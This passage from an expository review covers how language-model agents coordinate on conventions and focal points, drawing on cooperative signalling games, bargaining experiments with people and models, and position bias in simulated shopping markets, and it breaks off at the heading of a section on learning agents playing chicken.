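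Maini and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to keep its number more often. Groups did best partway through training, when copies sometimes kept their numbers and sometimes changed them. By the end, copies almost always kept their numbers, so groups could not correct their totals.

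## Agents from different developers that must share a convention

Copies of one model share every habit, which helps when they must choose the same action and hinders them when they must choose different ones. Models from different developers share fewer habits. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* measured the difference by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

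| Players | Just answering | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Different models matched each other less often than copies of the same model did, but more often than people did. Some of this agreement came from trying to match. About 6 per cent of answers were 1 when models were just naming a positive number, compared with 79 per cent when they had to match.

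Matching on one word is fairly easy. Agents may also need a convention for what a signal means or who goes first. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether models from different developers arrive at the same convention when they cannot agree on it beforehand, which researchers call zero-shot coordination.

### Text agents, code agents and cross-play

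Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what it has seen so far, and replies with one move. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program with a separate function for each player. The program then plays without calling the model again.

A code agent's self-play score is the average reward when both functions come from the same program. Cross-play combines functions from two programs. If J(i, j) is the expected reward when agent i plays the first role and agent j the second, the cross-play score of the pair is

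[J(i, j) + J(j, i)] / 2.

The two programs can come from different models or from one model that wrote them on separate occasions. Text agents don't write programs, so self-play for them means two instances of one model in different roles. The prompts explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it, which warned them that their partners might think differently.

### The Cat and Dog game

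The main test was a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can stop the game for a shared reward of 1, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or, without penalty, turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off. Bob then guesses, for a shared reward of 10 if right and −10 if wrong, or stops for 0.5.

If Bob reads Alice's signal correctly with probability q, signalling earns

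10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain. Signalling is therefore better only if q is above 0.75, and if Bob is as likely to misread the signal as to read it correctly, it earns nothing.

Bob cannot work out from the payoffs what the light means. The players score 10 whenever they share a convention, whether "on means cat" or "on means dog", and −10 whenever they don't. In *Off-Belief Learning*, ten agents that had each learned the game by self-play scored 10 in about half of their pairings with one another and −10 in the rest. Agents trained with the paper's proposed method removed the wall instead and scored 5 with every partner.

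Alice has to be the cautious player, because Bob can't recover the safe 5 once she has signalled. If Bob thinks that one animal has probability r, guessing it earns 20r − 10 on average, which beats stopping when r is above 0.525. Even a slight hunch about what the light means therefore justifies a guess.

### Two natural conventions

Text agents from different developers averaged well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but then reasoned that turning the light on usually corresponds to "Option A (Cat)" and leaving it off to "Option B (Dog)". The rules mention the cat first but don't give the animals letters. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light for an active warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and never considered stopping.

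Gemini 3 Pro kept to its convention, so two instances of it coordinated well. Other models had no convention. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on for both animals. Bob learns nothing from such a signal, so he has to guess, which is right half the time and earns zero on average. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 over 100 games, which is within the range expected by chance.

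GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the actions that suit an unknown partner. They almost always removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they stopped when they saw only a signal.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that the partner was an identical instance. A model with a consistent idea of the natural convention could have used this to earn 10. GPT-5.2 instead began turning the light on regardless of which animal it saw, and removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also removed the wall less often when the animal was a dog, down from over 95 per cent of the time to around half. The models behaved as if identical agents must share a convention, even though their own signals did not follow one.

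### More reasoning and newer models

The effect of longer reasoning depended on the model. For GPT-5 mini, the average reward fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because the model more often assumed a convention that its partner did not share. Hayler and colleagues report a similar decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the margins of error on its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too large to show a trend. Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more.

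| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Newer models were not consistently better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed it more often than its predecessor, and earned exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only by removing the wall. A model that rarely removes the wall could still do well with copies of itself if its signals depend on the animal and Bob reads them correctly, but it would take a large risk with an unfamiliar model.

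Some reasoning clearly helped, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think both played much worse when Hayler and colleagues switched it off. Other studies also find no simple benefit from more reasoning. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found that reasoning models were significantly worse than older models at tests of understanding what another player believes. In the experiments by Aharon and colleagues, model size predicted better results more consistently than longer reasoning did, though Qwen3-14B's success against the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking is an exception to that pattern too.

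### Red and blue lights, and a game in German

To test whether labels mattered, Hayler and colleagues changed "light on" and "light off" to a red light and a blue light. In a separate test, they translated the whole game into German. Neither change affects any payoff, so a model whose choices didn't depend on labels would have removed the wall as often as before.

With coloured lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B stopped the game more often when playing Alice, and even more often in German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini still sent uninformative signals under every description.

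The colours test the effect of labels more cleanly than the translation does, because translating changes every word in the prompt and a model may reason less well in German. But switching to colours also changed more than the actions' names. GPT-5.2 read a light that was on as a warning, and a choice between two colours may not suggest that reading.

German also reverses the alphabetical order that many agents relied on. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Suppose one agent reads the game in English and the other in German, and both use the first signal for the alphabetically first animal. If they agree on which signal comes first, they will disagree about the animal every time. This would be a form of independent relabelling. Hayler and colleagues raise this possibility, but their German test measured how each model played on its own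 and did not pair agents that read different languages.

### Alphabetical order as a convention

Alphabetical order was especially common among code agents, which often sorted the signals and the animals and then matched the two lists. Five models each wrote six programs for Cat and Dog. The table shows their average rewards.

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
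|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Almost every program worked with a copy of itself. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also each wrote compatible programs on separate occasions, while Claude Opus 4.5 often contradicted its earlier choice. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its exact values are unreliable. Pairs of programs from different models averaged −0.5, although removing the wall would have earned 5.

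The programs generally put the cat first but differed on the light. Some put "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant cat, while others treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, so a dark bulb meant cat. Alphabetical order also puts "off" before "on", which matches the second group.

In a ten-round version of the game, three models each chose a sensible convention, but no two of the conventions were compatible. The signals were a square and a circle, and Bob had to choose a blue or a red lever. The prompt listed square before circle and blue before red. Grok 4.1 Fast followed that order, so its square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro correctly sorted the words alphabetically, so its circle meant blue, and it explained that this rule did not depend on how the prompt presented the options. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square to mean "the same lever as last time".

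The same thing happened with rules about who goes first. Two agents travelling in opposite directions through a narrow tunnel had to pass a point with room for only one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent going right waits, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. Depending on which program gets which role, either both agents wait or both try to enter and block each other.

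Sorting can also lead an agent to overlook a much more obvious meaning. In the Hint–Guess game, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a target card in the other player's hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed 1C because the target was 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast held 1C, but it sorted both hands and guessed the second card in its own, 2A, because 1C was second in Claude's hand. Such failures were rare among text agents, which did about as well as people, but code agents relied on sorting so heavily that they performed poorly.

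### When the alphabet helps and when it competes

Alphabetical order helped the agents a great deal in Tiny Hanabi. Each of the two players gets a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice and replies with a letter. In a version that Hayler and colleagues modified to create a tie, the players can always earn 10 if the first uses A for one card and C for the other, and the second knows which letter stands for which card. Either assignment works. Choosing B is safe and earns 8.

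Code agents from different models averaged 9.53 in this version because almost all of them settled on A for card 1 and C for card 2. Methods that ignore action names can't choose between the two conventions, so they take the safe payoff of 8.

In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs make one convention best, which is A for card 2 and C for card 1. The average fell to 6.48, although having a single best convention should make the game easier. Some programs chose the convention with the best payoffs, while others assigned letters to cards in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used A for card 1 and B for card 2 and called this natural, although that convention earns only 9 on average even when the partner follows it.

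Another game isolates this conflict. Alice chooses a row from A to D, and Bob, after seeing the row, chooses a column from 1 to 4. Only one column is active, and only Alice knows which. The players earn something only if Bob chooses the active column and that column has a payoff in Alice's row. Each row has payoffs in only two of the four columns.

| Alice's row | Column that pays 1 | Column that pays 1.01 |
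|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

Under the alphabetical convention, A means 1, B means 2 and so on, and the players always earn 1. Under the best convention, B means 1, D means 2, A means 3 and C means 4, and they always earn 1.01. If Alice uses one convention and Bob uses the other, they earn nothing whichever column is active.

A simpler version offered one lever that paid 1.01 and another marked with a big red arrow. If the marked lever paid 1, an agent should choose the 1.01 lever whenever it thinks its partner will do so with a probability above 1/2.01, or about 0.498. The extra 0.01 therefore hardly affects the choice as money, but it could serve as a focal point. The arrow could too, and the difficulty was that the two pointed to different levers. All six of Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably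 followed the higher payoff in both of these games, while the others sometimes followed it and sometimes did not.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Different models do not always fail when they play together. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another a limited number of hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points out of 25 and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Their scores did not collapse, as those of agents trained by self-play often do with unfamiliar partners.

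A hint in Hanabi, unlike the light in Cat and Dog, has a literal meaning, such as "these cards are 1s", so it remains useful to a partner with different habits. Hayler and colleagues also point out that teams in the Hanabi study kept their points after losing their last life, instead of scoring zero as they would under the usual rule. This makes a misunderstanding less harmful to the score.

A smaller version with one life used the stricter rule. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s to point out the newer one, which was playable. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never hint at a useless card and played the older one. It was a duplicate, and the team scored zero.

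Conversation may reduce this problem by letting one agent propose a convention. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), agents solved mazes through dialogue, and the success of mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first.

### A shared principle against arbitrary conventions

Developers cannot agree on a convention for every game their agents might meet, but they could agree on general instructions. Hayler and colleagues add such instructions, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to each agent's prompt. They adapt the idea from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), whose training method discourages agents from relying on interchangeable labels.

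The hand-written definition requires an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent must check whether another equivalent signalling convention could replace the one it is using, and whether two similar players could swap roles. This is in effect a relabelling test written in words. "Light on means cat" fails because "light on means dog" would work equally well, whereas removing the wall passes because it needs no convention.

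With the definition, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned 5 in all 80 games of Cat and Dog, playing five games in each of the 16 possible combinations of Alice and Bob. They averaged 3.3 without help and 4.3 when the prompt included examples of good play from three other games, but the difference between those two averages could easily be chance.

Tests of text agents in most other games paired only instances of the same model, so they provide less evidence about partners from different developers. The table gives the average reward, with the percentage of failed games in brackets. A failure is a reward at or below a threshold set for each game.

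| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast alone | With the definition | GPT-5.2 alone | With the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) | 4.50 (9%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| Ten-round signalling | 95.80 (4%) | 50.00 (0%) | 82.71 (16%) | 50.00 (0%) |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 (23%) | 8.22 (5%) | 8.92 (10%) | 7.64 (18%) |
| Tiny Hanabi with a tie | 7.80 (21%) | 7.78 (3%) | 7.88 (20%) | 7.20 (13%) |
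| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 (14%) | −15.86 (30%) | −13.00 (10%) | −13.72 (10%) |

Across nine games, the definition reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts make the definition look better than it was, because for each model they include two ten-round signalling games in which the average reward fell by between a third and a half.

The reward fell because the definition stopped agents from forming a convention when they had time to do so. Bob can stop in the first round for 0.5 points, learn which lever was correct, and so work out what Alice's signal meant. If Alice keeps using the same code, the remaining nine rounds earn 10 points each, for a total of 90.5. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that did this in a harder version, where neither player knew beforehand which signal each of Alice's buttons would produce. Giving up points to reveal the lever every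 round earns only 50 in total. Both players know the code after the first round, but it still fails the definition's test because it is arbitrary.

The ban on arbitrary roles caused a different problem in Brittle Bridge. Two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000 points. One player has to go first, but any rule about who goes first could just as well be reversed. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score improved because the bridge stopped collapsing, but more games failed because each player waited for the other. Copies that must choose different actions need the kind of role assignment that the definition discourages.

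Code agents gained much less. In Cat and Dog, the average for programs from different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5, and in the game with the red arrow the agents consistently chose the 1.01 lever. Results elsewhere improved little, and Hayler and colleagues found that the revised programs rarely handled unusual situations. In Tiny Hanabi with a tie, where the alphabet had worked so well, the average for different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe 8. This was probably because some programs stopped using the alphabetical signal while others kept it.

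### Finding a principle automatically

Hayler and colleagues also searched for a better definition automatically. They began with five candidates and ran 20 rounds in which GPT-5.4 edited an existing definition or wrote a new one. Grok 4.1 Fast then wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a critic model revised any program that broke the definition. The programs then played one another. A new definition survived if no other candidate did at least as well in both games and better in one.

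The winning definition was about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one. Under it, agents should prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The hand-written version's criterion is whether a convention is arbitrary. The winning definition depends instead on how a partner might understand an action, so it could in principle permit an arbitrary code that earlier rounds have already made clear.

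The search used only code agents, but the definition it found also helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, more than the hand-written one did. It brought modest gains when programs from different models played together. When Hayler and colleagues tried it across models, it did not improve coordination between separate programs from the same model. Neither definition raised the scores of text agents in the small version of Hanabi.

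## Bargaining and markets, where the two sides want different outcomes

The agents in the last section shared every reward, so they had no conflict over which convention to use. In bargaining, both sides gain by agreeing, but they prefer different agreements. A label that makes one agreement stand out favors the player who prefers that agreement, which gives the other player a reason to ignore the label.

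Schelling expected labels to work as focal points even when the two sides want different outcomes. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) retells his example of two army commanders who want to stop advancing without a battle. A river or a ridge may be the obvious place to halt. A commander may accept it even if it leaves the other army with better ground, because each expects the other to stop there and the alternative is to fight.

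### When following the label costs something

The simplest game of this kind is the battle of the sexes. Suppose two players each choose X or Y and earn nothing unless they match. Matching on X pays player 1 the larger amount L and player 2 the smaller amount S. Matching on Y pays them the other way round. If player 2 thinks that player 1 will choose X with probability r, choosing X earns player 2 rS on average and choosing Y earns (1 − r)L. Player 2 should therefore choose X only if

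r > L / (L + S).

The probability r must be above one half when L equals S, and above two thirds when L is twice S. In the second case, player 1, who prefers X, only needs to think that player 2 will choose X with a probability above one third.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how far players' interests can conflict before a label stops helping them coordinate. They labelled the options X and Y, kept the smaller payment at $5 and varied the larger one. The table shows their results, as the review reports them, alongside the threshold from the formula.

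| Payments for a match | Chance of X that player 2 must expect | Players who chose X | Expected matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 50% | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 50.5% | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 54.5% | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 66.7% | 48% | 47% |

With equal payments, most people treated X as the obvious choice. A difference of ten cents removed X's advantage, although it hardly changed how often one player had to choose X for X to be the other's best choice. Even at $10, player 2 would still have done best to choose X if player 1 had kept choosing it 76 per cent of the time. The cost of following the label therefore cannot explain by itself why X lost its advantage. The unequal payments seem to have changed what people expected of each other.

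At $5.10, people matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. The players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. If the two roles had equal numbers of players, the table implies that about a quarter of the favoured players chose X, compared with about three quarters of the others. Most people in both roles chose the match that paid the other player more. At $6 and $10, most people in both roles chose their own favourite instead. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people were reasoning in levels. For example, a player who expects a partner to try for the larger payment chooses the partner's favourite, and if both players do this, they fail to match.

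Larger stakes do not help players coordinate on a label when they want different outcomes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, ran similar games with payments ranging from a tenth of the original size to three times that size. People matched on the salient label more often as the stakes rose when the payments were equal, but not when they were unequal. With unequal payments, the matching rate stayed about the same and close to the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random but is more likely to pick their own preferred option.

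### Cues that people follow despite a conflict

Some cues help players coordinate better than the letter X does. The review describes a battle of the sexes game run by Cooper and colleagues, in which a match paid one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs settled on the row player's favourite in 19 per cent of cases, and in 62 per cent when the row player moved first, although the column player could not see the move. Moving first changes neither the payoffs nor what the second player knows about the first player's choice. It does make one player stand out, much as a player number does, and both players can use that to decide who gets the better outcome.

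People may also follow a cue only partly. In another experiment in the review, Mehta and colleagues dealt each player four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, which the players had to divide by each naming a demand without talking. If the demands added up to more than £10, there was no agreement. The number of aces in each player's hand suggested a division, though holding more aces gave no extra bargaining power.

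When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent demanded £5 and 33 per cent demanded £2.50. Of those with three, 52 per cent demanded £5, 24 per cent demanded £6 and 12 per cent demanded £7.50. Players with one ace were thus more likely to demand a share proportional to their aces than players with three were. At these rates, only about 4 per cent of unequal pairs would have demanded exactly £7.50 and £2.50.

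*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) found stronger effects with a different design. Each player proposed which of a set of valuable objects to take, and cues that did not affect the payoffs linked particular objects to particular players. These cues were powerful focal points and increased the players' total earnings.

The contrast with X and Y may arise because the two games present the choice differently. An option called X that pays one player $5.10 and the other $5 makes the inequality obvious. When players divide objects, a cue can give each of them something, and they have to work out the totals themselves. But the experiments also differ in other ways, so the presentation is only a plausible explanation.

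Hiding the other player's payoffs does not make the cues effective again. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, although this information could not help them coordinate. The cues had little effect on how often they succeeded. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025), people claimed nearby discs more often than distant ones, but some players favoured by the layout did not take the advantage. The players who held three aces or stood to gain ten cents behaved similarly.

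### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues also gave language models the Bargaining Table, a game in which nearness is the cue. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board. The board also holds several disks, each worth points.

1. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players.
2. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value and the other gets nothing for it.
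3. If they disagree about a disk, each loses 20 per cent of its value.

With five disks, each player has 32 possible assignments, which makes 1,024 pairs. The 32 pairs that agree on every disk are the Nash equilibria without random choices, including the one in which blue gets everything and the one in which orange does.

The penalty for disagreeing is too small to discourage greedy claims. Suppose a player thinks the partner will concede a disk worth v with probability r. Claiming the disk earns rv − 0.2(1 − r)v on average. Conceding it earns −0.2rv on average, because the players also disagree if each assigns the disk to the other. Claiming is better whenever r is above one seventh, so a player should concede only if it thinks the probability that the partner will claim the disk is above six sevenths.

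Nearness can provide that certainty. A disk's position has no effect on its value, so it works as a label, and both players see the same board. In one game, blue's square is in row 6, column 2, and the opponent's is in row 6, column 9. Two disks worth 3 points each are nearer to blue, and the other three, worth 3, 2 and 1, are nearer to the opponent. If each player claims only the nearer disks, both earn 6 points. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. If blue claims everything while the opponent follows the nearness rule, blue earns 6 points for the nearby disks but loses 1.2 on the rest.

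Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play blue in ten such games against choices that university students had made as orange in an earlier study. They compared the models with students playing blue and with two simple programs, one that assigns each disk to the nearer player and a greedy one that claims every disk. The table shows total points over the ten games, and the last column follows from those totals. When two greedy programs play each other, they contest every disk and lose 20.8 points each, so the disks are worth 104 points in total, and every contested point lowers the pair's combined score by 1.4 points.

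| Blue player | Blue's points | Students' points as orange | Share of disk value contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 36% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 39% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 30% |
| Nearness program | 31.7 | 33.9 | 26% |
| Greedy program | 37.5 | −11.1 | 53% |

The larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the students playing against it earned 13 points more. A game misses an equilibrium whenever the players contest at least one disk, and Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B missed equilibria about as often as the nearness program. Both sides still did better with the program, and this was also true when the model played orange.

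Playing greedily earned blue the most points because the students conceded often enough. The students' choices had already been recorded, so they could not respond to a greedy opponent as they might in repeated play. GPT-oss-120B did not exploit them even when instructed to maximise its own payoff. It earned 27.3 points with that instruction, slightly less than without it. More reasoning made little difference to the payoffs, as in the matching questions.

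The results suggest, but do not prove, that the model used nearness. The prompt gave only the coordinates of the squares and disks, so the model had to work out the distances. A direct test would swap the two players' squares and leave the disks in place, which should reverse the assignments if the model follows nearness. Swapping the colour names would show whether the model also favours one of the words. Aharon and colleagues report neither test.

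### Language models in the battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, each copy of a model may choose the option it prefers, as Gemma 4 e4B seems to have done in the earlier single-round games. Repeated play gives the copies a chance to settle on the same option. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of agents play ten rounds. If both chose Option A, one agent earned 10 points and the other 7. If both chose Option B, the scores were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither earned any points.

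On average across five languages and several personality combinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated fairly well from the first round and almost always matched by the last. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B agents tended to choose opposite options at first. GPT-4o agents later coordinated moderately well, Mistral Large agents still mismatched somewhat more often than they matched, and Llama agents remained largely uncoordinated. Coordination dropped sharply when the prompt gave agents a "selfish" personality. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

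The experiment doesn't show what the successful agents coordinated on. Option A came first and was the first agent's favourite, so a preference for the letter, for the first option or for the first player would produce the same choice. Buscemi and colleagues named the players "agent1" and "agent2" to keep the names neutral, but the effect of moving first on people suggests that numbering the players may not be neutral in this game. The agents also saw the history of play, so one chance match could have set a precedent.

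Shared relabelling is especially informative when the players disagree about which match is best, because it can move points from one player to the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pair always matches and chooses A, player 1's favourite, 80 per cent of the time. Player 1 then averages 9.4 points and player 2 averages 7.6. If an experimenter swaps the letters for both players and the pair still chooses A 80 per cent of the time, the averages swap too. If the pair instead keeps choosing player 1's favourite outcome 80 per cent of the time, whatever its letter, the averages stay the same.

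Buscemi and colleagues do not report swapping the labels. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels in their battle of the sexes, but they scored the joint payoff, which would not change if gains moved from one copy of the model to the other. So neither experiment shows whether an arbitrary letter decides who gets the better deal.

### Equal splits in negotiation

When bargainers have no other guide, they often divide things equally. Isoni and colleagues classify an equal split as a payoff-based focal point because it can stand out through the payoffs alone. People may also choose it because they think it is fair, so it is weaker evidence about focal points than a label is.

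The split that players treat as equal can still depend on how the experimenter describes the game. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, two players divided 100 points. Each point gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes had different cash values. Players who knew only their own prize usually agreed on 50 points each. When both players knew both values, they often agreed on a split that gave them equal expected winnings.

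*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied a similar problem with language models. Two agents bought resources such as wood and stone from a shared stock to complete private projects. They exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the stock of any resource, neither earned anything. Pairs drawn from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each. Every model could solve the scenarios alone when given full information.

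When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs achieved 63.2 per cent of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18.0 per cent without. Pairs of different models also tended to do better in these conflicts than two copies of the same model. Claude and GPT-5 mini asked for too much in 10.6 per cent of rounds when paired with each other, compared with 30.0 per cent for two copies of Claude and 22.7 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

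The agents asked for identical quantities of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness", a shortcut that avoids finding out what the other agent needs. But about 48 per cent of all rounds also fell short, averaged across all pairs and levels of conflict, so the comparison does not suggest that equal splits did much harm. An equal split may even have been a safe choice for agents that had not worked out a better one.

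In a further test, the prompt showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects, and the share of rounds with an equal but inferior split fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent. Roth found the same kind of change when players learned both prizes. But the pair did not reach the best joint result more often (52.9 per cent before, 50.0 per cent after). The agents became more likely to repeat an earlier allocation that they could have improved.

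Proposals in the conversation were another cue. Agents usually suggested what their partner should take in their first message, if they did so at all, before either had learned much about the other's needs. Claude accepted 44 per cent of such proposals, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent. Yao and colleagues varied the resource names and swapped which agent spoke first to keep either factor from distorting the averages, not to measure how names or speaking order affect a bargain.

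### First offers and search results

An agent's tendency to accept early offers can determine which business makes a sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay for one.

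Every model tested favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. At the low end, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent when hiring contractors. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first.

Position in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses were listed in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. But the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57.1 per cent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 per cent for contractors.

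An agent that takes the first proposal loses nothing if the proposals are equally good, but it does worse if a better offer arrives later. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that customers did worse when their agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them, but they did not test this explanation separately.

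### The top row of a shopping page

Position had a large effect when agents bought directly from a page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and badges at random, then estimated how much each feature, including position, affected an agent's choice. The next table applies their estimates to eight identical products. An agent with no position bias would choose from the top row 50 per cent of the time and from each column 25 per cent of the time.

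| Model | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without becoming less attractive. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move allowed an increase of about 17 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect. When the agents received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini the third.

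GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a clear position bias in this shop but almost none in the search results of Magentic Marketplace. One possible reason is that the agents in Magentic Marketplace talked to businesses before buying, so they saw an order of proposals as well as an order of search results. The two studies also used different products, prompts and page layouts.

A model update can change which position the model favours, even when the shop stays the same. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. The update also shifted a substantial share of purchases from some products to others.

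### From one side's habit to a shared expectation

These order biases move gains from one seller to another, but they are not yet focal points, where each side makes its choice partly because it expects the other side to make the matching one. A buyer's agent that takes the first of several identical offers would do so whether or not any seller expected it, though a seller who discovers the habit can profit by replying faster.

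A habit could turn into a focal point, as in this invented example. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each visit one of two marketplaces and can trade only if they choose the same one. After fees, trading on the first marketplace is worth 6 to the buyer and 5 to the seller, and trading on the second is worth 5 to the buyer and 6 to the seller. The buyer's agent always picks the marketplace at the top of its list, which is the first one. If the seller's agent doesn't know about this habit, it may well go to the second marketplace, where its fee is lower, and the two can't trade.

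The seller's agent expects to do better on the first marketplace if it thinks the probability that the buyer will be there is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. It then accepts the worse fee because of the order of the list, which has nothing to do with the value of the trade. If the buyer's agent comes to expect the seller there, a later version has a reason to keep choosing the first marketplace even if it has lost the habit of picking the first option listed.

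Neither market study tested whether agents form such expectations. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier sales. In the ACES shop, a seller's agent could rewrite a product's description but could not choose its position. Differences between models would also make these expectations hard to form, since a seller would need to know which model and version was shopping. A seller who had learned that the preview version preferred the bottom row, and relied on it, would have been in the wrong place after the update.

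## How action letters steer what agents learn in training

Unlike the shopping agents in the last section, agents that learn by playing each other change with experience, and a preference for one letter at the start of training can determine which equilibrium they reach. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* while checking a different result. They had trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, to play the game of chicken.

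### Two learners playing chicken

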